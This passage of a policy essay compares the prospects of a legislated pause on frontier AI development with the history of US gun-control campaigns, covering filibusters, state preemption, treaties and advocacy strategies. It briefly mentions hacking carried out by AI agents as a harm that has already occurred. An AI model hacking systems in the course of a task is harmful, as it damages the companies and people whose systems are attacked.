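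A pause would also bind only a handful of companies, whereas Question 3 in Maine would have burdened ordinary gun owners. Opponents could still try to persuade people that a pause threatened them personally, as the NRA did when it warned about a registry.

Gun-rights supporters needed nothing from Congress to keep private sales unchecked. AI companies also benefit when Congress does nothing about a pause, but they want it to override state AI laws, and that would take Hunt's 60 votes too. In the next Senate, Democrats could block such a law on their own. This gives supporters of stricter AI rules something to trade, which gun-control supporters rarely had. That may be partly why Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive, although her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the change.

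Opinions and positions on AI also change faster. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter" of AI development. By the election he had promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, and he still lost. Politicians' positions on background checks, by contrast, have barely moved in a decade. A serious AI accident could change many minds within weeks, which Newtown did not do, because fewer politicians have spent their careers defending one side on AI. But the speed of AI could also be a problem for a pause, because Congress can be slow to act. It took seven years to pass the Brady bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal that would suspend some state powers for just three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead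 on AI Regulation*).

A president can do more about AI without Congress than about private gun sales. The Commerce Department already decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China, and the FRONTIER Act would let it suspend dangerous AI work in the United States. But the next president can reverse such decisions, as Trump has done with Biden's gun rules.

A president could also negotiate with China, and the Sanders-Casar bill would make international agreements official policy. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, more than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, but it can be easier to pass if the president belongs to the more sceptical party. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 for Ronald Reagan's treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Many Republicans might have distrusted the same treaty from a Democrat. If Trump changed his mind about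 AI, which he has shown little sign of doing, he could probably bring more Republican votes than any campaign could.

Campaigners for a pause have to ask people to act on a forecast, because the worst harms they fear haven't happened. Gun-control campaigners can point to shootings such as Newtown, and the victims' parents can sit in the Senate gallery. The feared AI harms that have happened, such as hacking by AI agents, affected mainly companies.

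### What advocates might do

One strategy is to recruit single-issue voters. In December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, with a budget of at least a million dollars, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Phil Aroneanu, its director, told AP that the "let it rip" position would "break dramatically" once it started to give way. The strategy is worth trying because even 2 percent of supporters switching their votes would matter to a senator.

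The nuclear freeze movement is a reason for doubt. It won most of the state referendums on a freeze in 1982 and got a resolution through the House in 1983. Reagan opposed the freeze and still carried 49 states in 1984. The movement may have pushed him towards the later treaty, but few people who voted for a freeze seem to have voted against him over the issue. The NRA also took decades to turn gun owners into single-issue voters.

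Other advocates want to keep support in both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican one. The new House caucus has the same aim, and it has a chance to succeed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, as saying that the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". If Republican politicians come to agree, Trump's main argument against a slowdown will lose some of its force with them.

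The objection is that bipartisan measures tend to be weak. The House caucus promises to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership, which rules out a pause unless China accepts one too. The 2022 gun law probably won Republican votes in part because it left private sales alone. Republicans who support AI rules also run risks that Democrats don't. Several whom Public First supported lost in November, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, but it was a bad year for Republicans and AI may have had nothing to do with their losses. Advocates may not be able to keep the parties together anyway, since Trump can polarize the issue with a single post.

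Advocates could instead seek narrow federal bills and state laws. Goss thought the early gun-control groups had neglected this approach. It suits current politics because Democrats will have 30 governors, and Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, are about to enter the House. Incident reports and audits could also give the government the information it would need to enforce a pause later.

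Narrow bills can still meet opposition. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill by Wiener that would have required safety plans for only the largest models, after several AI companies had opposed it. Fiefia withdrew his bill in Utah this year, though he plans to bring it back. A narrow law that passes may also satisfy the public without slowing AI development. With an audit requirement, for example, the government would learn more about a dangerous model, but the company might still build it. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, argued after the midterms that advocates "need to go big" because events will move too quickly to take one issue at a time.
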